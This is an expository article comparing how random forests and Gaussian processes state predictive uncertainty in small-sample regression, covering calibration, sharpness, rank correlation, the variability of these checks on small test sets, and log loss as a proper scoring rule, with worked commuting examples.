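# Predictive uncertainty from random forests and Gaussian processes in small-sample regression

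## Regression from few examples and the two models compared

Random forests and Gaussian processes are two methods for regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, such as a price or a temperature, from inputs that are already known. (Predicting a category instead, such as the species of a plant, goes by the name of classification.) A regression model learns from training data, a list of cases for which somebody has recorded both the inputs, or features, and the quantity of interest, the target. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, write the usual assumption about such data as

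$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for the target, $f$ for an unknown function and $\varepsilon$ for noise that differs from case to case. The analyst sees only $x$ and $y$ and has to estimate $f$. To find out how good the estimate is, the analyst keeps some cases back as test data, lets the model predict their targets, and compares the predictions with what actually happened.

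Regression datasets vary widely in size. One of the textbook's examples, about the forces needed to move a robot arm, has 44,484 training cases and 4,449 test cases. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (Liu, Luong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "small data regime" that runs from about ten training points to a few hundred at most. Data are this scarce when every point requires a laboratory experiment or a long computer run. A single simulation of a metal-forming process can take hours or days, so an engineer may only be able to run a few dozen.

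A small dataset makes a model harder to test as well as to train. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) tested his method on an ozone dataset of 330 cases by setting aside a random tenth, training on the rest, and repeating this 100 times to get a stable average error. But an average error does not show how far off the prediction for one particular design might be, which an engineer often needs to know. For instance, Liu and colleagues point out that in black-box optimisation, the search for the best input to a process by trial and error, the uncertainty of the predictions helps to decide what to try next.

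A model can supply this information as a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the unknown target at a given input. Here it will usually be a normal distribution, described by its mean (the prediction) and its variance (how far the target may plausibly fall from the prediction).

### Noise and model uncertainty

That variance has two different sources, noise and model uncertainty. Suppose a commuter records the departure time and journey length on twenty mornings, always leaving between 7:00 and 8:00. Journeys that start at 7:30 differ by several minutes from day to day because of traffic lights and school buses. This scatter is noise, and it would remain even if the commuter knew the true average for a 7:30 start. A 6:30 start adds model uncertainty, because the commuter has never left that early and does not know the average journey time. A few trips at 6:30 would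 reduce this uncertainty.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the commuter's uncertainty about the 6:30 average has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the two are independent, their variances add, 16 + 9 = 25, and the predictive distribution for a 6:30 journey has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. After sixteen trips at 6:30, the variance from model uncertainty falls from 9 to about 0.9 and the total standard deviation falls to about 4.1 minutes, but more trips can't bring the total below the 4 minutes that come from noise.

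Much of the literature calls noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and model uncertainty "epistemic". Definitions vary between authors, but the core is fairly stable. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, defines noise as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew exactly how the target depends on the inputs. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) adds the assumptions that noise does not depend on the choice of model and that model uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. Noise is often called "irreducible", which is a little too strong because, as *JUCAL* notes, measuring an additional feature can reduce it. If rain explains part of the scatter at 7:30, a commuter can reduce the noise by also recording the weather.

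The two kinds of uncertainty need not rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of methods for estimating model uncertainty, uses an artificial regression problem to separate them. For inputs below 0.4, the noise is low but the function is hard to learn, so one would expect high model uncertainty. Above 0.4, the noise is high and the function is simple. The paper also warns that, for any model, bias and approximation error distort the estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. A model with the wrong assumptions can fit the wrong function and still produce a narrow distribution around it.

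### Random forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. A regression tree divides the range of the inputs into cells and predicts a constant in each. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes the procedure. The algorithm starts with a single cell that holds all the training points. It splits the cell in two along one of the inputs, using the cut that most reduces the variance of the targets around their cell averages. It then splits each new cell in the same way, and stops when a cell holds fewer points than some minimum. The final cells are the tree's leaves. For a new case, the tree predicts the average target of the training points in the leaf that contains the new inputs.

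Four of the commuter's mornings will do as an illustration:

| Departure | Journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | 20 |
| 7:20 | 22 |
| 7:40 | 34 |
| 8:00 | 36 |

The average is 28 minutes and the variance is 50. A cut at 7:10 separates the first morning from the other three and lowers the variance within the cells to about 28.7. A cut at 7:30 gives cells with averages of 21 and 35 and lowers the variance to 1, so the algorithm cuts there. Other cuts between 7:20 and 7:40 would separate the points equally well, but Breiman's forests always use the midpoint. If the tree stops there, it predicts 21 minutes for a departure at 7:29 and 35 minutes for one at 7:31. It also predicts 21 minutes for a departure at 6:30 or 3:00 in the morning, because those times fall into the same leaf.

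A single tree is unstable because changing a few training points can move its cuts. Breiman's remedy was to grow many trees, make them differ from one another, and average their predictions. Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training data with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. With $n$ cases and $n$ draws, the chance that a particular case stays out is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is 0.36 for fifty cases and approaches 0.37 for large datasets, the "about one-third" that Breiman mentions. The left-out cases can serve as test data for that tree, and its error on them is the out-of-bag error. To make the trees differ further, the algorithm also considers only a random subset of the inputs at every cut and takes the best cut among those. Biau and Scornet give the defaults of a widely used software package: 500 trees, a third of the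 inputs at each cut, and no further cutting of cells with fewer than five points.

Why should averaging help? Breiman proved that, for trees whose predictions are right on average, the mean squared error of the forest is at most

$$\bar\rho \times \text{(average mean squared error of a single tree)}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two trees. If all trees make the same mistakes, $\bar\rho$ is 1 and the average gains nothing. If their mistakes differ, they partly cancel. On the ozone data, Breiman estimated an average error of 32.5 for single trees and a correlation of 0.55, which puts the limit at about 17.9. The forest's error on the test cases was 16.3, or half that of a typical tree. Looking at fewer features per cut lowers the correlation but makes each tree worse, and in regression Breiman found that a fairly large number of features worked best.

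A random forest returns a single number, the average of its trees' predictions, rather than a predictive distribution. The usual way to get a variance is to measure the spread of the individual trees' predictions. Liu and colleagues remark that uncertainty quantification for forests "is not straightforward".

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process instead starts with a probability distribution over functions. Before any data are observed, some functions are already more probable than others. Formally, a Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, here the values of $f$ at all possible inputs, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. It is defined by a mean function, often zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values of the function at any two inputs.

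Rasmussen and Williams use the squared exponential kernel as their running example. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it sets the correlation between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change significantly. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. With a length scale of 20 minutes, knowing the commuter's average journey time at 7:00 helps a good deal in predicting the average at 7:20, but hardly at all in predicting the average at 8:00. The other two hyperparameters are the variance of the function itself and the variance of the noise. The analyst usually estimates all three from the training data.

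A Gaussian process learns as if it drew a huge number of functions from the prior distribution and discarded those that disagree with the observed data. (With noisy data, a function only has to pass near the points.) The average of the remaining functions is the prediction, and their variance, called the posterior variance, measures the model's uncertainty. These functions lie close together near training points and spread out far from them. In practice, matrix algebra gives the exact mean and variance without sampling, because the distributions are normal. The predictive variance for a new observation is the posterior variance plus the noise variance.

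Gaussian process prediction is much older than machine learning. Rasmussen and Williams trace the basic theory to Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener in the 1940s, with relevant work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele as early as 1880. Its best-known early use was in mining. In the early 1950s the South African engineer Danie Krige noticed that blocks of ore that looked rich from their samples tended to have lower grades than expected when mined. Krige corrected for this by moving the sample average for each block towards the average of the whole deposit. The French mathematician Georges Matheron generalised this into a weighted average of individual samples, with the weights that minimise the variance of the estimation error, and named the method kriging. Those weights depend on how strongly the ore grades at two places correlate given the distance between them, and the kernel plays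 this role in a Gaussian process. In 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues used the approach to model computer simulations, including one of an electronic circuit whose inputs were six transistor widths. Christopher Williams and Carl Rasmussen described it for a machine learning audience in 1996.

### One smoothness everywhere, or steps

With few training points, most of the input range lies in gaps between them, where a model's predictions depend heavily on its assumptions. The squared exponential kernel, like most common kernels, depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the Gaussian process assumes the same degree of smoothness everywhere. Suppose the commuter's journey time is flat until 7:20 and then climbs steeply as the schools open. A length scale short enough to follow the climb implies that journey time could vary just as fast in the flat stretch, so the model's predictions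 between points there are more uncertain than they need to be. A length scale long enough to suit the flat stretch smooths the climb away. The standard model also assumes a single noise variance for all inputs, and the artificial problem in *Position* fits neither assumption well.

A tree can fit uneven functions because it puts its cuts where the targets change and leaves flat regions alone, but its predictions are not smooth. Averaging softens the jumps, because trees grown on different bootstrap samples have cuts in different places, but the average of 500 step functions is still a step function. Liu and colleagues hold that this lack of smoothness often leads to poor performance on small datasets, while Gaussian processes do less well than they could when smoothness varies across the inputs. Kernels whose length scale changes with the input are available, but according to the same paper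 they tend to be hard to compute and may need careful prior assumptions. Those assumptions are hard to make with only forty data points.

Two training points are enough to show how the models differ. Suppose inputs 0 and 1 have targets 0 and 1, respectively. A tree that is allowed to split two points cuts at 0.5 and predicts 0 below the cut and 1 above it. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and very little noise fits a smooth curve through or very near both points, and the length scale determines the curve's shape. A straight line also fits the data perfectly, as does a step at 0.5 or at 0.9. At input 0.8, the line gives 0.8, the first step gives 1 and the second gives 0, so any sensible predictive distribution there should be fairly wide. The data constrain the prediction at input 5 even less. Both models can produce a mean and a variance at either input, but they compute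 the variance in entirely different ways. Comparing them requires a way to check which model's stated uncertainty better matches its errors.

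## What it means for stated uncertainty to match actual error

A single outcome cannot show whether a predictive distribution was right. If a model predicts that a commute will take 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, and it takes 37, the model may have been overconfident, or the commuter may have met an unusual number of red lights. Test data provide only one error per case, not the true uncertainty, so any check has to pool the errors of many predictions. There are several such checks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

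Most checks start from the standardised error, which is the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation that the model states for test case $i$, and $y_i$ is the target. The 37-minute trip has a standardised error of 7/5 = 1.4. Suppose the model predicts five more journeys, which is far too few to judge it by but enough to show the arithmetic:

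| Stated standard deviation (minutes) | Error (minutes) | Standardised error | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −4 | −1.33 | 1.78 |
| 4 | +2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −3 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| 6 | +9 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

### Average calibration

A model is calibrated on average if the mean square of its $N$ standardised errors is close to 1:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2 \approx 1$$

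The mean square for the five journeys is 0.98. A value above 1 means that the errors are larger than the model stated (overconfidence), and a value below 1 means that they are smaller (underconfidence). At a mean square of 4, typical errors are twice the stated standard deviation. *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Allison, Stephenson and Pyzer-Knapp, 2023) calls a mean square of 1 "weak" calibration and treats it as necessary but not sufficient. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) instead uses the variance of the standardised errors and assumes that the errors average about zero. Checking that average separately helps to distinguish a model that consistently predicts too high from one that understates its uncertainty.

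Each error has to be divided by its own stated standard deviation before averaging. Comparing the mean squared error with the mean stated variance ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error. Pernot built an artificial dataset of 5,000 errors with correct standard deviations and then shuffled the standard deviations at random. The ratio of the two averages stayed at 0.98, but the variance of the standardised errors rose from 1.02 to 53.8 because some large errors were now paired with tiny standard deviations.

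### Coverage at every level

Suppose 75 of 100 predictions are exactly right and the other 25 are off by two stated standard deviations. The mean squared error, in units of the stated variance, is 25 × 4 / 100 = 1, so the model passes a test that requires this mean to be 1. But if the errors followed the stated normal distributions, about 50 of the targets would fall within 0.67 standard deviations of the prediction and about 95 within 1.96. Here, 75 fall within each interval.

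The share of targets that fall inside an interval is its coverage. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, ask for correct coverage at all levels at once. Let $q_i(p)$ be the value below which target $i$ should fall with probability $p$. For a normal predictive distribution this is $\mu_i + \sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the corresponding value for a standard normal distribution (1.28 for $p = 0.9$). The observed frequency is

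$$\hat{C}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \le q_i(p)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the target lies below the value and as 0 otherwise. The model is calibrated in this sense if $\hat{C}(p)$ is close to $p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The coverage of the central 90% interval, for instance, is $\hat{C}(0.95) - \hat{C}(0.05)$.

A calibration curve plots $\hat{C}(p)$ against $p$, and good calibration puts it on the diagonal. When a model is overconfident, too many targets fall in both tails of its predictive distributions, so its curve lies above the diagonal for small $p$ and below it for large $p$. Kuleshov and colleagues summarize the curve with a calibration error, the sum of $(p_j - \hat{C}(p_j))^2$ over a grid of levels $p_j$. Chemists often use the area between the curve and the diagonal, called the miscalibration area. If the analyst computed the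 intervals by assuming a normal distribution, both measures depend on that assumption. When Pernot drew errors from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal and gave each the correct standard deviation, the average check was satisfactory (0.96), but the curve still deviated slightly from the diagonal.

### Sharpness

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, even for a forecaster that ignores useful information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean changed from case to case. An ideal forecaster knew the mean. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always predicted the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological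 one, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Narrowness of this kind is sharpness, which Kuleshov and colleagues measure as the mean stated variance:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i^2$$

A lower value is sharper. The formula contains no targets, so a model can be as sharp as it likes by stating tiny variances, whether or not they are right. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. (The log loss rewards both in a single number.)

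### Ranking

An engineer with forty candidate designs may care less about the size of the stated uncertainties than about their order. Do the larger ones go with the larger errors? The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The analyst ranks the test cases by stated standard deviation, ranks them again by absolute error, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each case. Without ties, the correlation is

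$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the table of journeys, the standard deviations have ranks 1 to 5 and the absolute errors have ranks 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

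### Models that pass one check and fail another

Two changes to the stated uncertainties of the five journeys show that a model can have one of these properties and lack another. The first change gives every journey the same standard deviation, equal to the root mean squared error of 4.7 minutes. The second divides each original standard deviation by ten.

| Stated uncertainty | Mean squared standardised error | Targets inside the 90% interval | Mean variance | Rank correlation |
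|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 4.7 minutes everywhere | 1.00 | 4 of 5 | 22.2 | undefined |
| Original divided by ten | 98 | 0 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.7 |

The constant model has a mean square of exactly 1 because its standard deviation comes from the same five errors. A standard deviation estimated from other, similar data would still give a value close to 1. But the model gives the commuter no reason to doubt one prediction more than another, and its rank correlation is undefined because all its stated uncertainties are equal. Good average calibration is therefore no evidence that a model's stated uncertainties can identify its bad predictions. A constant standard deviation is still the right answer if the noise is the same everywhere and the function is equally well known everywhere.

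Dividing every standard deviation by ten preserves their ranking but makes them useless as estimates of error in minutes. If the original standard deviations were correct for normal errors, the new 95% intervals would cover only about 16% of targets. Multiplying all the standard deviations by a single factor fixes this model, but rescaling the constant model still wouldn't show which predictions are likely to have larger errors.

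Calibration errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model states a standard deviation of 4 minutes for every journey, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes before 7:20, when traffic is steady, and 5.3 minutes afterwards. If each error is divided by 4 and squared, the mean is 0.25 for the early journeys and 1.75 for the late ones, which averages to 1 if half the test journeys fall in each period. The 95% intervals cover almost all of the early journeys and 86% of the late ones, or 93% overall, which is close to the stated level. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) shows a Gaussian process whose 95% interval contains less than 80% of the data yet is far too wide in places.

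Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, found that understated and overstated uncertainties cancelled out in real random forests. They examined nine forests, trained on between 100 and 150,000 molecules to predict a measure of solubility, and used the spread of the trees' predictions as the standard deviation. On 5,000 test molecules, the seven forests with at least 1,000 training points had a miscalibration area of 0.01 or less, almost perfect by that measure. But sorting the test molecules by stated uncertainty showed that the low uncertainties were too low and the high ones too high.

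Prediction intervals can have correct coverage at every level even when their widths are random. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the target always comes from a standard normal distribution. For each case, the forecaster draws an unrelated standard normal number and uses its absolute value as the width of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a Cauchy distribution, so the target divided by the random width has exactly the distribution that the forecast implies. The calibration curve therefore lies on the diagonal, even though the widths carry no information about the errors.

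Levi and colleagues propose a stricter definition. Among all cases for which the model states the variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error should equal $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2 \mid \text{stated variance} = \sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma^2$$

In practice, few cases have the same stated variance, so the analyst sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, divides them into bins, and compares the root mean squared error in each bin with the root of the mean stated variance. A plot of one against the other should follow the diagonal. A plot of this type showed that the forests' stated uncertainty did not match their error. The constant model still passes because it states the same variance for every case, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the stated standard deviations vary relative to their mean.

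Pernot's solution is to bin by an input as well. In the traffic example, binning by departure time shows the mean squares of 0.25 and 1.75. Binning by stated uncertainty cannot separate them because the stated uncertainty is always 4 minutes. Pernot calls calibration across levels of uncertainty "consistency" and calibration across inputs "adaptivity", and notes that researchers seldom test for adaptivity.

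### Why correct uncertainties rank errors imperfectly

A prediction with a large standard deviation can still have a small error. If errors are normal and the stated standard deviations are correct, about a third of errors are larger than one standard deviation and about a third are smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. If one of two independent predictions has twice the standard deviation of the other, it still has the smaller error about 30% of the time. With three times the standard deviation, it has the smaller error about 20% of the time.

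This limits the rank correlation, and the limit depends on how much the uncertainties vary. Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations, so the uncertainties were correct by construction. The rank correlation was 0.55 over a very wide range of standard deviations, and 0.31 when the largest was three times the smallest, which they consider more realistic for chemical data. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) points out that a model could reach 1 only by predicting the size of each individual error. Those predictions could then be used to remove much of the error.

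A rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error is hard to interpret without a reference value. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign of useful uncertainties, and another that took 0.52 as a warning not to rely on the ranking. To get a reference value, they draw artificial errors from the model's own predictive distributions, compute the rank correlation, and average it over about 1,000 repetitions. This average is the correlation expected if the stated uncertainties were right. For the forest with 100 training molecules, the expected correlation was 0.19 and the observed one was 0.11. The ranking was therefore worse than the forest's uncertainties implied, but the shortfall was 0.08, whereas a comparison with 1 would have suggested a near-total failure. Uncertainties can still be useful when the correlation is low. The largest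 forest had a correlation of only 0.14, yet typical errors in its most uncertain bin were nearly twice those in its least uncertain bin.

### What twenty test points can establish

These checks are themselves estimates from a finite sample. Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, prove that for a perfect model and $N$ independent test points, the variance of $\hat{C}(p)$ is $p(1-p)/N$. The reason is simple. Each target falls below its quantile with probability $p$, like a biased coin, and $\hat{C}(p)$ is the share of heads. The same argument holds for a central interval. With 20 test points and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is

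$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model will have all 20 targets inside its 90% intervals about 12% of the time, and 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. Conversely, a model whose "90%" intervals really cover 80% will show a coverage of 90% or more in about one test out of five. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 225 test points, and 1 point takes 900.

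The mean squared standardised error is no more precise. For normal errors, $z^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average over 20 points has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.32$. For a perfectly calibrated model, 95% of test sets give a value between 0.48 and 1.71. A model whose standard deviations are all 20% too small has an expected value of 1.56, which is inside that range. Heavier tails increase the standard error because a few extreme errors dominate the average. If the standardised errors follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, the standard error doubles to 0.63.

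Small test sets also make summary scores look worse. The calibration error squares the gaps between $\hat{C}(p)$ and $p$, so chance deviations in either direction increase it. Foldager and colleagues prove that its expected value for a perfect model is proportional to $1/N$. In their version, which averages the squared gaps over 20 levels, a perfect model tested on 20 points would score about 0.008 on average. That is worse than the 0.005 they measured for Gaussian processes and the 0.006 for random forests when the models were fitted to between 10 and 100 random points of artificial functions and tested on 5,000 points.

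The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is also unstable on small test sets. If the two are unrelated, its standard deviation with 20 points is about 0.23, so an observed value of 0.31, the maximum in the chemical example, is hard to distinguish from no relation. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against the measure partly for this reason.

Binning stops uncertainties that are too large from cancelling those that are too small, but it leaves fewer points for each estimate. With four bins of five points each, the mean square in each bin has a standard error of 0.63. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, flag bins with fewer than 30 points because poor sampling alone may move them off the diagonal. Even with 30 points, the standard error is 0.26. For heavy-tailed errors,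 *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that a bin needs about 1,000 points before a 95% confidence interval for the mean square reaches its stated coverage. A dataset of a hundred cases is therefore enough to detect gross miscalibration overall, such as standard deviations that are too small by a factor of two, but can hardly show whether the uncertainties are right in each region.

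### Repeated splits

An analyst with 100 cases can set aside a random 20 for testing, train on the other 80, and repeat this with a different 20, as Breiman did with the ozone data. A hundred repetitions yield 2,000 standardised errors. If these were independent, the standard error of a coverage estimate of 90% would be 0.7 percentage points.

The errors from repeated splits are not independent, because the same 100 targets each appear in about 20 test sets. One freak measurement is therefore counted about 20 times. The models also overlap, since any two training sets of 80 share about 64 cases, and most cases in one split's test set are in another split's training set. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) divides the variance of an average over splits into split noise, from the random choice of splits, and sampling variance, from the random draw of the dataset. Repeating the splits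 reduces only split noise. Refitting on the same split helps even less and, according to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), does not help at all if the algorithm is deterministic.

A common correction, due to Nadeau and Bengio, estimates the variance of the average over $S$ splits as

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{S} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the results from split to split. The usual formula has only the $1/S$. In the example, coverage would vary by about 6 points between splits of the same dataset. With 100 splits, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points, and the corrected one gives $6 \times \sqrt{0.01 + 0.25} \approx 3.1$ points. That is close to the 3 points one would get from testing 100 independent cases once each. Repetition has roughly halved the 6.7 points of a single test set, which makes it worth doing, but a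 thousand more splits would hardly improve on 3.

The same problem affects comparisons between two models. A t test on the differences in their scores across random splits treats every split as a new experiment. Dietterich (1998) found that this test has a high probability of detecting a difference where none exists, and concluded that nobody should use it. Analysts can use the corrected variance in the t test, although *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) cautions that the correction is approximate and "does not create independent data".

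## Log loss as a score for predictive distributions

Separate checks of calibration, sharpness and ranking can favour different models, so an analyst who has to choose one usually wants a single number. The most common choice is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the observed value, averaged over all test cases, with lower values being better.

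A normal predictive distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ gives the value $y$ the density

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The logarithmic term is a charge for width. It depends only on the stated variance and falls as the distribution narrows. The fraction is half the squared standardised error, and it rises as the distribution narrows, unless the prediction was exactly right. For the journey that took 37 minutes instead of the predicted 30, the two terms trade off as follows:

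| Stated standard deviation (minutes) | Charge for width | Charge for error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 6.13 | 7.74 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 0.98 | 3.51 |
| 7 | 2.86 | 0.50 | 3.36 |
| 20 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 3.98 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the absolute error, which is unknown in advance. If a model must use one variance for many predictions, the average loss is lowest when that variance equals their mean squared error.

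The five journeys in the previous section have an average log loss of 2.72 with their original standard deviations. Using a standard deviation of 4.7 minutes for every journey raises the loss to 2.97. Both versions are calibrated on average, but the original is sharper. Dividing the original standard deviations by ten raises the loss to 48.8.

### Proper scores

A score is only useful if misstating the uncertainty cannot improve it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the target follows the distribution $q$ but can report any distribution $p$. A score is proper if reporting $q$ minimises the forecaster's expected loss, and strictly proper if every $p \neq q$ gives a higher expected loss. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their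 beliefs, in 1950. John McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956. The log loss goes back to a 1952 article by I. J. Good, whom Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also credit with the general idea of propriety.

The proof for the log loss takes two lines. If the target really follows $q$, stating $p$ instead costs on average

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln q(y)] = \int q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy$$

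This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, the integral is at least $\int (q - p)\,dy = 1 - 1 = 0$. The inequality is an equality only at $x = 1$, so the integral is zero only if $p$ and $q$ agree.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the sum of the squared error and the stated variance, which penalizes both inaccurate predictions and wide distributions. If the true variance is $s^2$ and the stated variance is $\sigma^2$, a forecaster with the right mean has an expected score of $s^2 + \sigma^2$, which is lowest when the forecaster claims no uncertainty. Rewarding the density without taking its logarithm has a similar flaw. When the target follows a standard normal distribution, an honest forecaster scores 0.28 on average, while one who states the right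 mean and a standard deviation close to zero scores almost 0.40.

Gneiting and Raftery show what this does to real forecasts. They scored 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather simulation with different starting conditions. Each forecast was a normal distribution centered on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to their spread multiplied by a factor $r$. The spread was too small, typically 2.13 millibars compared with a typical error of 3.30, so $r$ had to be above 1. The log loss was lowest at $r = 2.41$, but the density reward was highest at $r = 0.05$, which makes the forecasts nearly certain.

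### What a wrong standard deviation costs

Suppose the predicted mean is right and the errors have standard deviation $s$, but the model states $\sigma$. The expected squared error is $s^2$, so the expected log loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + s^2/(2\sigma^2)$. An honest model would have $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The difference is the expected excess loss:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

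This is the simplest case of the divergence between two normal distributions, which Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, gives for any number of dimensions. It depends only on the ratio of the stated to the true standard deviation:

| Stated standard deviation | Expected excess log loss |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the true value | 47.2 |
| Half | 0.81 |
| Equal | 0 |
| Double | 0.32 |
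| Ten times | 1.81 |

Log loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence because the penalty for error grows with the inverse square of $\sigma$, while the penalty for width grows only with its logarithm. Understating $\sigma$ by a factor of two adds about 2.5 times as much expected loss as overstating it by the same factor, and at a factor of ten the ratio is 26.

If $\sigma$ is wrong by a small fraction $\delta$ in either direction, the excess loss is about $\delta^2$, so a 10% error in the standard deviation adds about 0.01. A small test set can't reliably detect differences of this size. Suppose two models make the same mean predictions, but one has the correct standard deviation and the other has 80% of it. The second has an expected excess loss of 0.058, but on 20 independent test points the difference between their average losses has a standard error of 0.09. The overconfident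 model has the lower average loss in more than a quarter of such tests.

If the predictions are also off by a constant amount $b$, $s^2 + b^2$ replaces $s^2$ in the fraction, and the best standard deviation to state is $\sqrt{s^2 + b^2}$. Stating this larger standard deviation reduces the extra log loss caused by the bias but does not eliminate it.

A wrong variance need not make the point predictions less accurate. Allison and colleagues studied Gaussian processes that predict from only the nearest training points. They proved that, as the dataset grows, a wrong length scale or function variance stops mattering, but a wrong noise variance still raises the log loss by almost exactly the amount the formula gives. Their simulations included a noise variance set to twice the true value, which in the limit raises the log loss by about 0.10 per prediction and leaves the mean squared error unchanged.

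### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness in one number

Averaged over $N$ test cases, the log loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sigma_i + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

The middle term measures sharpness, and the last is half the mean squared standardised error, which is used to check average calibration. No separate term measures accuracy, but smaller errors reduce the last term directly and also allow smaller predicted standard deviations without overconfidence.

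Different combinations of accuracy and calibration can therefore produce the same log loss. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, but which predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected log loss of 2.23. A perfectly calibrated model whose errors are 2.24 times as large has the same expected loss. An engineer would probably prefer to take the more accurate model and double its predicted standard deviations, but could not tell from the log loss alone that this option exists. Allison and colleagues found that approximate Gaussian processes could be badly calibrated even when their mean squared error and log loss did not show it, so they report calibration separately.

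Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition, common in meteorology, that separates the components mixed together in the score. The expected score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem, measured as the expected loss from always forecasting the long-run distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the information in the forecasts would reduce that loss if they were perfectly calibrated. Miscalibration is the loss added by errors in the forecast distributions, and it can exceed the reduction from discrimination.

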